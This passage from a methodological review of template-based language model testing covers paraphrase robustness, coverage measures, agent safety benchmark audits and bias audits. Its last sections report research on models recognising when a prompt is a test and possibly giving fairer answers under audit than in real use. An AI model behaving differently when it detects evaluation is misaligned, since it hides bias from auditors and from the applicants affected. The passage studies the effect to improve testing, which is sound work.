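Jev-1.14 had a strong bias that hardly changed between versions, and it never refused. GPT-6 Luna's bias varied more, and its refusal rate rose from 10% to 61% when 0 stood for the highest intelligence instead of the lowest. It refused less often in the two versions that changed only the wording. Wongso and colleagues count all four versions as preserving the meaning, but reversing a scale also makes the task harder. Jev-1.14 also had trouble with the reversed scale. When asked to rate infant mortality itself on that scale, it spread its probabilities almost evenly over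 the possible ratings.

Refusals can distort a comparison between wordings. On the reversed scale, GPT-6 Luna's correlation covers only the 39% of places it rated, and those may differ from the places it refused to rate. The nearly unchanged correlation, −0.49 against −0.48, is therefore weak evidence that the bias stayed the same. When the researchers gave place names instead of coordinates, the correlation on the reversed scale was −0.01, against −0.62 with the original question.

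In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran reran part of their hiring test with two paraphrases of the instruction, changing "Rate its priority" to "score its priority", for example. Five models rated applications from 1 to 5 under names that suggested different racial groups. With the first paraphrase, applications with Black names averaged 3.01 and those with White names 3.43. The full test with the original instruction had shown almost no gap, so the paraphrase seemed to have produced a substantial bias.

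The cause was how the smaller test matched names with applications. The program assigned names in a repeating cycle whose length shared a common factor with the number of applications, so each application kept receiving names from the same part of the list, and Black names ended up on weaker applications. With the original instruction, those same applications had already averaged 2.96 under Black names and 3.39 under White names, so the gap existed before anyone changed the wording. When Vohra and Ravikiran compared the two groups on the same applications, the effect of the paraphrase shrank from −0.32 to −0.01 (interval −0.07 to 0.06). They then reran the test with every application assigned equally to each group and again found no effect.

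This mistake is easy to make when a tester runs only part of an expansion. The full set of combinations pairs every name with every application, but a subset is balanced only if someone selects it to be.

### Why the results differ

The most obvious difference is in the models. RoBERTa is far smaller than current models, and for the sentiment test it learned the task from about 1,200 examples. A model that handles the passive voice poorly will make errors that depend on sentence structure, and some of those errors will affect men and women unequally. Newer models make fewer such errors, but GPT-6 Luna's behaviour shows that the form of a question can still strongly affect how current models respond.

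The studies also reworded different parts of the input. Seshadri and colleagues reworded the whole input, a sentence of five to ten words. Vohra and Ravikiran reworded only the instruction and left the application, which contained all the relevant facts, unchanged. Rewording only the instruction is less likely to change a model's output, so their result does not show that the same models would be equally steady if the applications were reworded.

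The size of the original effect may matter too. Vohra and Ravikiran found no significant racial difference in any format after correcting for multiple comparisons, so there was little for a paraphrase to reverse. Jev-1.14's bias was so strong that small disturbances could not hide it. Several of the unstable results in 2022 were weak effects, but the reversal in the passive voice started from a gap of 11 points, so a weak original effect cannot explain it.

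A mismatch like the one in the hiring test probably doesn't explain the 2022 results, because the original and reworded templates used the same kinds of fillers in the same placeholders. Running the 2022 rewordings on current models would show how much of the difference comes from the models. Until someone does, the stable results from 2026 are too few to justify skipping the check on a new suite, since they cover only two paraphrases of one hiring instruction and a few versions of one set of questions about places.

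### A reporting procedure

A tester can apply most of this without advanced statistics:

1. State the number of templates, the number of cases from each, which templates share filler lists, and how many answers the model gave to each case. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) asks for the number of groups and the correlation within them in every report.
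2. Publish the result for every template. If there are too many for a table, give the lowest, middle and highest rates and release the rest as a file.
3. Choose the weights before running the model, and say what they are. If pooling all cases and weighting templates equally lead to different conclusions, report both.
4. Give r, the design effect and a standard error that allows for shared templates. If the templates also share fillers, use a model with an adjustment for each.
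5. With fewer than about ten templates, show the separate rates and leave out the interval, or take r from earlier results on the same suite. Even with ten or twenty, say that the interval is probably too narrow.
6. Compare two models template by template, and say on how many templates each did better.
7. Write several rewordings of each important template before seeing any results, and have someone else confirm that they keep the meaning and the label. Treat a change of scale or answer format as a separate test.
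8. Run every rewording with the same fillers and the same documents as the original. If the budget allows only a subset, first compare the groups on that subset with the original wording, which would have exposed the mismatch in the hiring test.
9. Report refusals and unreadable answers separately for every wording, and compare scores only on cases that the model answered under both.
10. Publish the results for all the rewordings, including their direction. An average near zero can come from several small effects or from large ones that cancel out.

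## Judging how much realistic input a suite covers

A failure rate applies only to the kinds of sentence that the suite contains, even if the interval around it is narrow. Whether a model will receive such sentences in use is a question of coverage. Researchers use that word for at least four different things, and a suite can do well on any one of them and badly on the rest.

| What the suite covers | Usual measure | What the measure misses |
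|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Share of a written list that has at least one template | Anything absent from the list |
| Wordings | Overlap between test cases, or number of different sentence structures | Whether anyone writes such sentences |
| Parts of the model | Share of the model's internal states that the cases reach | Whether the labels are right and the text makes sense |
| Real input | Distance between the suite and text from users | Rare inputs that a sample of real text hardly contains |

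### Capabilities on the list

Capability coverage is the easiest kind to compute. If a team lists twelve capabilities and has templates for nine, it covers 75% of its list. But a single template may represent a capability poorly. BERT failed 13% of the cases in one of CheckList's negation tests and 85% in another, so a team that marked negation as covered after writing only the easier test would have overestimated how well BERT handles it.

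The list of capabilities may also be too short. When Ribeiro and colleagues invited Microsoft's sentiment team to try CheckList, the team already had its own tests for negation and emojis and had been through many rounds of customer bug reports. In about five hours, the team thought of roughly 30 tests, ran about 20, and found many bugs it had not known about. It also added capabilities to the list, such as handling whole paragraphs as well as single sentences.

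In the user study with 18 practitioners, templates raised the number of cases per test from 5 to 198 but added few serious bugs. The number of bugs closely follows the number of capabilities that each group tested:

| Help given | Capabilities tested | Serious bugs | Bugs per capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2 | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| Capability list | 7.5 | 5.5 | 0.7 |
| List and templates | 7.8 | 6.2 | 0.8 |

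A bug counted as serious if the participant rated it at least 3 out of 5, meaning it was worth investigating and fixing. Someone who had written none of the tests rated the bugs again, with nearly identical results. The study may understate the value of templates, because the group using them had to learn a new tool within the same two hours. It also covered only minimum functionality tests, not the other two types.

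### Variety of wording

Templates can produce many test cases that are almost identical. *TestAug* (Yang, Haque and colleagues, 2022) cites a CheckList test whose questions all ask whether a man or a woman would reject the other if the two were alone, with only the names changed. Two measures reveal this kind of repetition.

Self-BLEU, which Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Texygen*, builds on BLEU, a score for how closely a sentence matches one or more reference sentences. BLEU takes the share of the sentence's single words that also occur in the references, the same share for pairs of adjacent words, and so on up to a chosen length. It then computes the geometric mean of these shares, with a penalty for sentences shorter than the references. For Self-BLEU, each of the N sentences in a collection takes its turn, with all the others as references:

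Self-BLEU = (1/N) × the sum of BLEU(sentence, all other sentences).

A score of 1 means that every sequence recurs somewhere else in the collection, and a lower score means more variety.

Counting the different syntactic paths in a suite measures the variety of its grammar, regardless of the words. A parser arranges each sentence as a tree, and a path is the chain of labels from the top of the tree down to one word. In "We loved the food", the path to "food" is sentence, verb phrase, noun phrase, noun. The sentence has four paths, one for each word.

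Take a suite of three sentences, of which two are "We loved the food" and "We loved the crew". If the third is "We liked the food", the sentence about the crew shares three of its four words and two of its three pairs with the others, so its BLEU score is √(3/4 × 2/3), or 0.71. The other two sentences score 1.00 and 0.50, and the average is 0.74. Different third sentences give these results:

| Third sentence | Self-BLEU (words and pairs) | Distinct paths |
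|---|---|---|
| We liked the food | 0.74 | 4 |
| The food was good | 0.71 | 7 |
| They praised every seat | 0.47 | 4 |

"The food was good" adds a new structure but hardly changes Self-BLEU, because it reuses familiar words. "They praised every seat" uses entirely new words in the old structure. A tester who reports only one of the two measures can therefore miss repetition in either the words or the structure.

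Neither measure accounts for meaning. Replacing "liked" with "hated" would reverse the opinion without changing either number. Random strings of words would get an excellent Self-BLEU score. Montahaei, Alihosseini and Soleymani Baghshah (2019) explain in *Jointly Measuring Diversity and Quality* that ordinary BLEU has the opposite fault, because a program that repeats one good sentence gets a high score.

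Self-BLEU also depends on the maximum length of the word sequences it compares. One text generator tested by Zhu and colleagues scored 0.916 with sequences of up to two words and 0.408 with up to five. Adding sentences to a collection also tends to raise the score, because each sentence then has more references to match. Two suites' scores are comparable only if they are computed with the same maximum sequence length and samples of equal size.

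Self-BLEU is partly predictable when a template is expanded with every combination of its fillers. In the 60 sentences from "I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}", every sequence of up to three words occurs in at least one other sentence, so Self-BLEU for sequences up to that length is exactly 1, and adding a hundred more nouns would not change it.

### Parts of the model that the tests reach

Software testers often record which lines of a program their tests run, because tests can't reveal a fault in a line they never run. Neuron coverage applies this idea to neural networks, whose neurons are units that each output a number. The original measure is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one test case. A finer version divides the range of each neuron's outputs on the training data into equal bins and counts the bins that the suite reaches. If a neuron's outputs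 range from −2 to 2 and there are four bins, test cases that produce −0.5, 0.2 and 0.7 reach two of them, so the suite covers 50% of that neuron's range.

Sekhon, Ji and colleagues (2022), in *White-box Testing of NLP models with Mask Neuron Coverage*, adapted the finer version to transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. They track the numbers that represent each token after each layer, and the attention weights, which set how much one token influences another. For texts of up to 128 tokens, BERT has about 1.3 million token values and 2.4 million attention weights, many of them irrelevant to any given task. Mask Neuron Coverage therefore counts only bins that belong to words, or pairs of words, that matter to the model's predictions:

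coverage = (W + λA) / (W_all + λA_all).

W is the number of these bins that the suite reaches for token values, and A is the number it reaches for attention weights. W_all and A_all are the corresponding totals, and λ sets how much the attention weights count.

A program can use the measure to shrink a suite by going through the test cases in order and dropping any that add too little coverage. Once it has kept "I liked the cabin crew", for example, it drops "We like this food" and "I liked this aircraft", because they produce the same pattern of attention. On 23 CheckList sentiment tests, this filtering removed about 63% of the cases.

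The remaining cases are probably no better at finding faults. Sekhon and colleagues report that the failure rate rose by 13.8 percentage points for BERT and 7.3 for RoBERTa, but these averages use the best of ten thresholds for each test. Averaged over all ten, the failure rate rose by 1.6 points for BERT and fell by 1.9 for RoBERTa. A random selection would on average leave the rate unchanged, so the filter did little better than chance for BERT and slightly worse for RoBERTa. The best threshold is a poor guide because a strict one may leave only a few cases, which may all happen to be failures. On the test that changes people's names, BERT failed 5% of the original cases, 17% of the filtered cases on average, and 100% at the best threshold.

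In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether coverage tracks faults. They took 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and made two slightly altered copies of each, one that the model still classified correctly and one that it got wrong. In one question, the typo "Htow" for "How" was harmless, while "medicwne" for "medicine" caused a mistake. If coverage tracked faults, the copies that caused mistakes should have raised it much more than the harmless ones. Over 33 combinations of coverage measure and model type, they raised it by only 0.28 percentage points more on average. The largest difference on the original measure came from models built like GPT-2 with a high threshold, where mistakes raised coverage by 0.041 and harmless changes by 0.019. With a low threshold, ordinary texts already activated every neuron in BERT, so the altered copies could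 not raise coverage any further.

The same measures were better at detecting variety. They behaved as expected in 26 of the 33 combinations when the texts became more diverse, and in 30 when the texts came from more categories. Neuron coverage is a reasonable way to find redundant cases in a large expansion, but a high value is not evidence that a suite would expose the model's faults. It also cannot identify false alarms, because a garbled or mislabelled sentence can increase coverage as easily as a good one. *AEON* (2022), a method for rating test cases, was designed to address this limit. Measuring neuron coverage also requires access to the model's internal values, which outside testers of commercial chatbots do not have.

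### Resemblance to real input

To learn whether a suite resembles real input, a tester has to set it beside text that people wrote, ideally a random sample of messages to the system under test. Four comparisons need only standard tools:

- **Length.** Compare the median number of words and the range that contains the middle 80% of texts. Texts of equal length can still have nothing else in common.
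- **Vocabulary.** Count what share of the word occurrences in the messages are words that the suite also contains. Leave out very common words such as "the", which would inflate the share. The count misses differences in meaning, such as the two senses of "poor".
- **Syntax.** Count what share of the distinct syntactic paths in the messages also occur in the suite. Parsers make more mistakes on text with typos and missing punctuation, and these mistakes add paths that do not really exist.
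- **Embeddings.** Use a program that represents each whole text, not just each word, as a row of numbers, and record how close each message is to its nearest test case. Two texts can be close and still need opposite labels, as "I loved the food" and "I didn't love the food" do.

The share of real messages with a similar test case measures a suite's coverage. The share of test cases with a similar real message measures its realism, which can be high even when coverage is low. For example, if half of an airline's messages are about food and half are about refunds, but every test case is about food, then every test case has a similar message while half of the messages have no similar test case.

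A low score is not always a fault, because templates are most useful for inputs that real text seldom contains, such as sentences about small minorities. A suite that matched the logs perfectly would include those inputs just as rarely.

In *Using Natural Sentences for Understanding Biases in Language Models*, Alnegheimish, Guo and Sun (2022) compared results from templates and natural sentences. They filled 17 templates, such as "The {} said that", with occupations and measured how likely GPT-2 was to continue with "he" or "she". They then did the same with prompts based on Wikipedia sentences about the occupations. The Wikipedia prompts averaged 16.4 words and the templates 4.2. The table gives the average difference between the probabilities of "he" and "she".

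| Version of GPT-2 | Wikipedia prompts | Templates | Templates with "person" as the filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled | 0.051 | 0.173 | 0.120 |
| Small | 0.060 | 0.164 | 0.126 |
| Medium | 0.042 | 0.142 | 0.080 |
| Large | 0.038 | 0.175 | 0.131 |

The templates produced a gap roughly three to five times as large. More than half of that gap remained when "person" replaced the occupation, which means much of it had nothing to do with occupations. Alnegheimish and colleagues suggest that such short sentences give the model too little context, so it defaults to a general preference for "he".

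Part of the contrast may come from the measure, because the difference between two probabilities is small whenever both are small. The average gap was 0.006 after "wanted that" and 0.132 after "slept because", although "he" was about twice as likely as "she" in both. The researchers give these ratios for the templates but not for the Wikipedia prompts, many of which may make any pronoun unlikely. Those prompts are also only partly natural, because the researchers shortened them and added a final word to elicit a pronoun. One reads "A silversmith is a person who crafts objects from silver where". The comparison shows convincingly that the form of the prompt affects the result, but not which result is closer to the truth, and the researchers warn against calling either evaluation more accurate.

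### Whether results carry over to other sentences

A tester without access to real messages can ask someone else to write a second suite for the same purpose. Bhatt, Jain and colleagues (2021) did this at Microsoft, in *A Case Study of Efficacy and Challenges in Practical Human-in-Loop Evaluation*. Five annotators each wrote 18 to 25 templates from the same written description of what a classifier for offensive content should detect, and no two sets had a template in common.

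The researchers then retrained the classifier five times, each time adding 60% of the cases from one set to the original training data. The table gives failure rates in per cent. The last column is the average for the four models trained on someone else's templates.

| Template set | Original model | Retrained on the same set | Retrained on another set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.0 | 4.0 | 32.1 |
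| 2 | 20.1 | 0.0 | 13.4 |
| 3 | 28.2 | 0.0 | 17.3 |
| 4 | 26.4 | 0.0 | 19.4 |
| 5 | 34.1 | 0.0 | 23.6 |

The original model's failure rate was almost twice as high on the first set as on the second, although both authors had the same instructions. Differences in emphasis explain some of this. The third set, for example, has no templates about requests for unsafe content, such as instructions for making drugs.

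Retraining almost eliminated failures on cases from the same templates that were not used in training, but it lowered the failure rate on other people's templates by only eight percentage points on average. After training on the third set, the model failed 26.1% of the cases in the fourth, barely less than before. A developer who had only the third set would have concluded that retraining had solved the problem.

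Some of the learning did carry over, since scores improved in all 20 comparisons with another person's set. The improvement is unlikely to come from simply flagging more text. That would have raised scores too, because every template was offensive, but precision on an ordinary test set of 10,000 examples stayed close to 80%. The overall score on that test set also barely changed. Bhatt and colleagues infer that the ordinary test set lacks the sentences that would reveal the improvement. The result is equally compatible with an improvement mostly limited to sentences that resemble templates.

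Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022), in *Checking HATECHECK*, could separate these possibilities better because they also tested on real tweets. HateCheck groups its 29 functionalities into 11 classes, such as negation and threats. The researchers trained BERT on labelled tweets and then on about half of HateCheck, leaving a different part of the suite out of training each time. They compared these models with ones trained only on tweets.

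| Test material absent from HateCheck training | Effect of training on the rest of HateCheck |
|---|---|
| One identity group | Clearly better |
| One functionality | Better, by a smaller margin |
| One whole class of functionalities | No significant change |
| Real tweets | Significantly worse |

The improvement shrinks as the test cases become less like the training cases. Cases about a new identity group still come from the same templates as the training cases. When one functionality is left out of training, the model can still learn from others in the same class. For example, it may never see "[IDENTITY] lives do not matter" but still see "No [IDENTITY] deserves to die", which also belongs to the negation class. When the whole class is left out, the training data contains no similar cases.

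The extra training greatly improved the model's results on HateCheck but made it worse at classifying real tweets. Its errors on the tweets show how a model can learn the wrong pattern from a suite. HateCheck includes hateful sentences with spaces between the letters, to test whether a classifier can recognise hate disguised this way, but no harmless sentences written that way. One real tweet politely asked for a scholarship in spaced letters. The model gave the correct label, "non-hateful", a probability of 98% before the extra training and 1% afterwards. The proportion of hateful text may also have contributed to the errors, since it is 69% in HateCheck and 5% to 6% in the tweets.

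This is harsher than ordinary testing, in which the model never trains on the suite. But developers who repeatedly correct a model until it passes the same templates are doing something similar to training on them, so they need a second suite or a sample of real text to check each correction.

### What a pass shows

One failure on a correctly labelled case proves that a model can make that mistake, but a pass shows only that the model avoided it in sentences of one form. Ribeiro and colleagues gave commercial sentiment services a simple fairness test, and all of them passed by giving neutral answers to sentences such as "I am a black woman". The researchers conclude only that the services are not unfair enough to fail a test this simple.

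A model could treat every sentence of the form "I am a {PROTECTED} {NOUN}" alike and still associate certain jobs with men or women, because those sentences never require it to connect a person with a job. A different fairness test revealed this bias in a version of BERT trained to answer questions about a text. The model read sentences like "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and had to say who the doctor was. It wrongly chose the man 89.1% of the time. When the woman was the one who was not a doctor, it wrongly chose her only 3.2% of the time. With "secretary" the pattern reversed, and it wrongly chose the man in 4.0% of cases and the woman in 60.5%.

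Adding templates lets a suite cover more realistic input, but not all of it. Bhatt and colleagues note that if a round of testing finds no bugs, nobody knows how many more rounds would justify calling the model free of them. A report of a pass should therefore name the weakness tested and the form of the sentences, as in "no difference between identity terms in one-sentence self-descriptions", rather than claim that the model is fair.

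### Auditing safety tests for agents

The same limit applies to safety tests for agents that can send money or delete files. *Who Tests the Testers?* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents SafeAudit, a system that looks for dangers existing tests leave out. SafeAudit counts a new case as covered if the rules that prevent the old failures also prevent the new one. Comparing the wording of old and new cases would be unreliable, because two similar requests can expose different faults.

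1. For each case in an existing benchmark, a language model writes a specific rule that would have prevented the unsafe action. A program and a human reviewer reduce these to a short list that still handles the benchmark's cases.
2. A language model lists sequences of actions that a user might set off, works out how each could go wrong, and turns them into 500 new cases.
3. The agent attempts the new cases while the system adds the rules to its instructions one at a time. Another model judges whether each result is safe.
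4. The uncovered rate is the share of the new cases that remain unsafe with every rule in place.

In one case SafeAudit found, the user wants an agent to reply to an invoice email with the payment link from that email. The agent replies to the right email but copies the link from a different, forwarded message that may be malicious.

Chen and colleagues audited three benchmarks in four settings each and conclude that the benchmarks leave more than 20% of unsafe patterns uncovered. That figure does not hold everywhere. For AgentHarm, one of the three, the uncovered rate was below 20% in every setting with every agent. The rate also varies widely with the agent, as these results for the email setting of another benchmark, Agent-SafetyBench, show:

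| Agent's language model | Uncovered rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 56.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 52.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 21.2% |
| GPT-5 | 9.8% |

All six agents faced the same benchmark, so the rate depends on how well each agent applies rules to new situations as well as on what the benchmark lacks. Llama's fairly low rate may even reflect weakness, since an agent that cannot complete a task can do little harm. GPT-5's rates ranged from 6.6% to 13.4% across five settings. The main judge model is about 91.5% accurate, so its errors could account for much of a rate that low. Such errors are unlikely to explain GPT-4o-mini's high rates, which stayed between 44% and 55% in four settings with a different judge.

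Such an audit can prove that a benchmark has gaps, and the invoice case is a useful test regardless of the exact percentage. But the audit cannot measure all the remaining gaps, because the new cases come from a language model that also misses some kinds of input. Chen and colleagues found that the uncovered rate rose and then levelled off as they used more of the generated cases. A percentage tends to settle as a sample grows, so the levelling off doesn't show that the search was nearly complete.

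### Writing a coverage statement

A tester can put the useful measures into a short statement that accompanies the results:

1. Describe the input that the suite should represent: the system, its users, the language and the type of text.
2. Draw a random sample of real input from a stated period and remove personal data. If there are no logs, use the closest public text and say how it differs.
3. Have two people read about 200 texts from the sample and note which capabilities each one requires. This produces a list of capabilities with an estimate of how common each is.
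4. Give the number of templates for each capability, and name the capabilities that have none.
5. Report the number of distinct syntactic paths, and Self-BLEU with its sequence length and sample size.
6. Compare the suite with the sample by length, vocabulary, syntax and embeddings. For embeddings, have readers judge some pairs of texts first, and set the limit for "similar" where they usually agree that both texts raise the same issue.
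7. Ask a second person to write a smaller set of templates from the same description, without seeing the first set, and report its failure rate separately.
8. State what a pass would support and which common inputs it would leave untested.

Here is such a statement for an imaginary airline's sentiment classifier, with invented numbers:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Intended input | Customer emails to the airline, mostly in English |
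| Comparison sample | 1,000 random emails from October 2026, of which two people read 200 |
| Suite | 48 templates, 9,600 cases |
| Capabilities tested | 8 of 11, with 4 to 9 templates each |
| Capabilities not tested | Mixed opinions (46 of the 200 emails), sarcasm (14), switching between languages (4) |
| Variety of wording | 62 distinct paths; Self-BLEU 0.93 for up to three words, on 500 random cases |
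| Median length | 8 words in the suite, 71 in the emails |
| Vocabulary | Suite contains 38% of word occurrences in the emails, without the 100 most common words |
| Syntax | Suite contains 19% of the distinct paths in the emails |
| Embeddings | 24% of emails have a similar test case; 83% of test cases have a similar email |
| Failure rate | 6% on the suite, 17% on 20 templates by a second author |

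The classifier handles most short sentences that test the eight capabilities, though the second author's templates suggest that the 6% figure is too optimistic. The suite does not test mixed opinions, which occur in 23% of the emails. Most test cases resemble what customers write, but about three-quarters of the emails have no similar test case. The tester should therefore write templates for longer messages that combine praise and complaint before adding more nouns to the filler lists.

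## Whether models answer template prompts as they answer real requests

Current language models can often tell that a prompt is a test when it presents four identical résumés under four different names. If a model treats the names alike for that reason, but would not do so with ordinary applications, the suite will understate the bias that real applicants face. There is plenty of evidence that models recognise tests, but it is harder to establish whether recognition changes their answers, because the prompts that look most like tests are also those in which equal treatment is most obviously right.

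### How well models recognise tests

Needham and colleagues (2025) asked nine leading models to sort 1,000 transcripts into tests and real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best AUC in that study was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agent transcripts (guessing would give 0.5). Li and colleagues' own study of 12 newer models found AUCs from 0.76 (Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) to 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6).

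Whether a model says a prompt is a test depends heavily on how the researcher asks. On two sets of realistic work tasks, GPT-5.4 said at most 5% of the time that the likely motivation was to measure a model's performance. When asked whether the same transcripts came from a benchmark or from production, it chose the benchmark more than 89% of the time. A single phrase in the prompt can also affect the model's judgment. When one business task mentioned that the final message would be graded, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated this as decisive evidence of a test, but GPT-5.4 reasoned that real work is also reviewed.

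Models that appear to recognize a test may partly be reacting to its layout. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) cites Devbunova's finding that detectors trained on a model's internal signals, using benchmark questions and ordinary chats, mainly picked up the format of the prompt. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, by Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, used internal signals to study 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and found that recognition grew steadily with size. That trend may partly reflect growing sensitivity to format. Whether a model recognizes the test or reacts to its format makes little difference to a template writer, since either could make the test unrepresentative.

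### Prompts that resemble bias tests

In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, Gao and Kreiss (2025) varied how closely a prompt resembled a bias test. They recorded which pronouns six open models preferred for people with physical attributes such as a moustache or long hair. One version began "The word that immediately comes to mind when I hear [physical attribute] is", and another asked directly which gendered pronoun came to mind.

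They measured the effect as half the sum of the absolute changes in the shares of "he", "she" and "they". If "he" fell from 60% to 20%, "she" stayed at 20% and "they" rose from 20% to 60%, the effect would be (0.4 + 0 + 0.4)/2 = 0.4. For most models, the effect averaged around 0.5. The test-like wording consistently raised the share of "they" and lowered that of "he". When Gao and Kreiss added mentions of gender to two published benchmarks, the bias scores shifted significantly and sometimes reversed.

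Asking for a gendered pronoun is a different request from asking for a word, so some of the change may come from the models following the instructions. Gao and Kreiss also see no need to assume that the models knew they were being tested. If bias tests in the training data usually come with carefully neutral answers, a model could learn to give such answers to any prompt that resembles a bias test.

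### Equal shares of charitable aid

*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) compared obvious and disguised tests. Fourteen models read invented appeals for help with medical costs, rent or education and divided $10,000 among the people asking. In the obvious sets, the appeals were identical except for the names. In the disguised sets, the stories differed too, but were balanced so that over many sets no group had better stories than another.

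| Measure | Race varies | Gender varies |
|---|---|---|
| Sets split equally by the median model, obvious | 100% | 100% |
| Sets split equally by the median model, disguised | 2% | 28% |
| Average gap between groups, obvious | $36 | $25 |
| Average gap between groups, disguised | $121 | $102 |

The disguised gaps are three to four times as large, but some of the increase may be noise. Lukk averages the size of each model's gap and ignores its direction. That average is zero when a model splits the money equally, but when amounts vary with the stories, chance alone will push it above zero, even for a model with no bias.

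Lukk gives three possible explanations for the equal splits. The models may have detected an audit and responded in a socially desirable way, they may have learned a response to prompts that resemble published bias tests, or they may have split the money equally because that is correct when only the names differ. In other obvious sets, the appeals differed in the cause of the need, such as losing a job through weak sales or through drinking. The median model split the money equally in only 3% of these sets, which Lukk takes as a sign that the behaviour is specific to race and gender. But many people would accept the cause of a need as a reason for unequal help, so a fairer control would vary something irrelevant but uncontroversial, such as a hobby.

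The direction of the bias also depended on the format. When models rated appeals one at a time from 1 to 5, those with Black names scored 0.09 points higher than those with White names, and those with Hispanic and Asian names also scored slightly higher. When models ranked appeals side by side, those with Asian names ranked 0.067 positions lower than those with White names.

### The same question in hiring, lending and triage

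Vohra and Ravikiran, whose check on reworded instructions appeared earlier, tested whether this reversal occurs in more closely regulated decisions. They took 12 nameless profiles in each of three domains (job applications, credit files and emergency patients) and combined each profile with 40 full names, five for each combination of four races and two genders, to make 480 named profiles per domain. Five models (Qwen3.5, Kimi K3, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated each named profile from 1 to 5 and made a yes-or-no decision about it. They also ranked sets of four, with ties allowed. Including follow-up experiments, the study made 40,726 requests.

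The ranking sets came in four kinds, including the hobby control that Lukk's study lacked. In a separate session, the researchers showed each model a request it had received and asked what the request was for, once as an open question and once with five options.

| Four applications in one prompt | Tied | Called a fairness test, open question | Called a fairness test, with options |
|---|---|---|---|
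| Same profile, different races | 100% | 89% | 100% |
| Same profile, different hobbies or neighbourhoods | 100% | 89% | 100% |
| Different profiles, different races | 0% | 2% | 70% |
| Different profiles, same race and gender | 0% | 5% | 74% |

The models tied applications with identical profiles whether race or a hobby varied, so the ties are not a special response to race. They also called both kinds of set a fairness test equally often, so the study doesn't show whether they tied the applications because they recognised a test or because nothing relevant distinguished them. The sets with identical profiles don't show how a model treats race when profiles differ, and a suite made only of such sets would have given all five models a perfect result.

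The last column is a poor measure of recognition. The sets in the bottom row contain no contrast between groups, yet the models chose "fairness test" for 74% of them when it was among the options. Even for single applications, Gemini chose it 96% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 5 chose it 10%. The open question gave a more plausible 0% for single applications, but an unvalidated keyword rule scored those answers. Both questions came after the decision, so the answers show what a model can say about a request but not what influenced its ranking.

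### How the disguise works

In a disguised set, the four applicants differ in quality as well as in name, so no single prompt looks like a comparison of races. The balance comes from the arrangement of many prompts, known as a Graeco-Latin square. Here is one with four prompts, where 1 is the strongest profile and 4 the weakest:

| Prompt | Listed first | Listed second | Listed third | Listed fourth |
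|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | White, 1 | Black, 2 | Hispanic, 3 | Asian, 4 |
| B | Black, 3 | White, 4 | Asian, 1 | Hispanic, 2 |
| C | Hispanic, 4 | Asian, 3 | White, 2 | Black, 1 |
| D | Asian, 2 | Hispanic, 1 | Black, 4 | White, 3 |

Applicants of each race have each level of quality once and appear in each position once. A model that ranks only by quality will therefore give every group an average rank of 2.5. If a model ranks the White applicant above the better-qualified Black applicant in prompt B and makes no other mistake, the averages become 2.25 for White applicants and 2.75 for Black applicants.

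Varying the quality of the profiles disguises the test but makes it less sensitive, because a preference for certain names can change a ranking only when it outweighs the difference in quality. Profiles closer in quality would reveal smaller biases but would also look more like an audit.

The square also cancels the effect of the order in which applicants appear. Order did affect the rankings, and applicants listed first gained 0.11 positions. This is 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest effect of race or gender on rankings, but the estimates are too uncertain to say that order mattered more. If a suite always listed the same group first, this advantage would look like bias.

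### What the audit could have detected

None of the 36 planned comparisons (four groups, three domains and three formats) remained significant after correction. In hiring, Black names had an advantage of 0.047 rating points, about half of what Lukk found for charitable aid, and the yes-or-no decisions differed by only 0.2 percentage points.

A result like this is informative only if the audit could have found a bias that was there. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore planted disparities of known size in the triage rankings and checked whether their analysis recovered them. The figures are in standard deviations:

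| Planted | Recovered | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The analysis clearly detected the two larger disparities but could not distinguish the smaller ones from zero. Lukk's ranking penalty of 0.067 positions corresponds to about 0.06 standard deviations here, so the analysis could miss it. Because the disparities were added to the rankings and not to the applications, this check tests only the statistics, not whether a model's bias would have appeared in this format.

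The researchers added 600 disguised sets for hiring after seeing the first results. The larger sample rules out a hiring penalty of more than 0.052 ranking positions for Black names. In lending and triage, the audit could reliably detect only effects of at least 0.132 and 0.232 positions, respectively, so it could have missed a penalty of the size Lukk reported.

The study does not refute Lukk's finding on charitable aid. When the same five models read Lukk's appeals, both effects were in the published direction, but neither was significant. The study also allowed ties, whereas Lukk required a strict order, which forces a model to make arbitrary choices. Some of the original effect may have come from those choices.

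### Adding realistic context to the same résumés

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) comes closest to directly comparing bare and realistic prompts. Karvonen and Marks gave models real résumés under different names, with an instruction not to discriminate, and asked whether to interview the candidate. The realistic version added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. Some prompts also included an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

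With the bare prompt, four open models had gaps of about two percentage points or less between Black and White candidates. Adding details about Meta raised the gap for one of them, Mistral Small 24B, from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points with the same details. The bias consistently favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men, and it persisted after the researchers deleted the diversity language from Meta's description. Asking the models to reason before answering removed the gap, but adding the top-10% rule brought it back.

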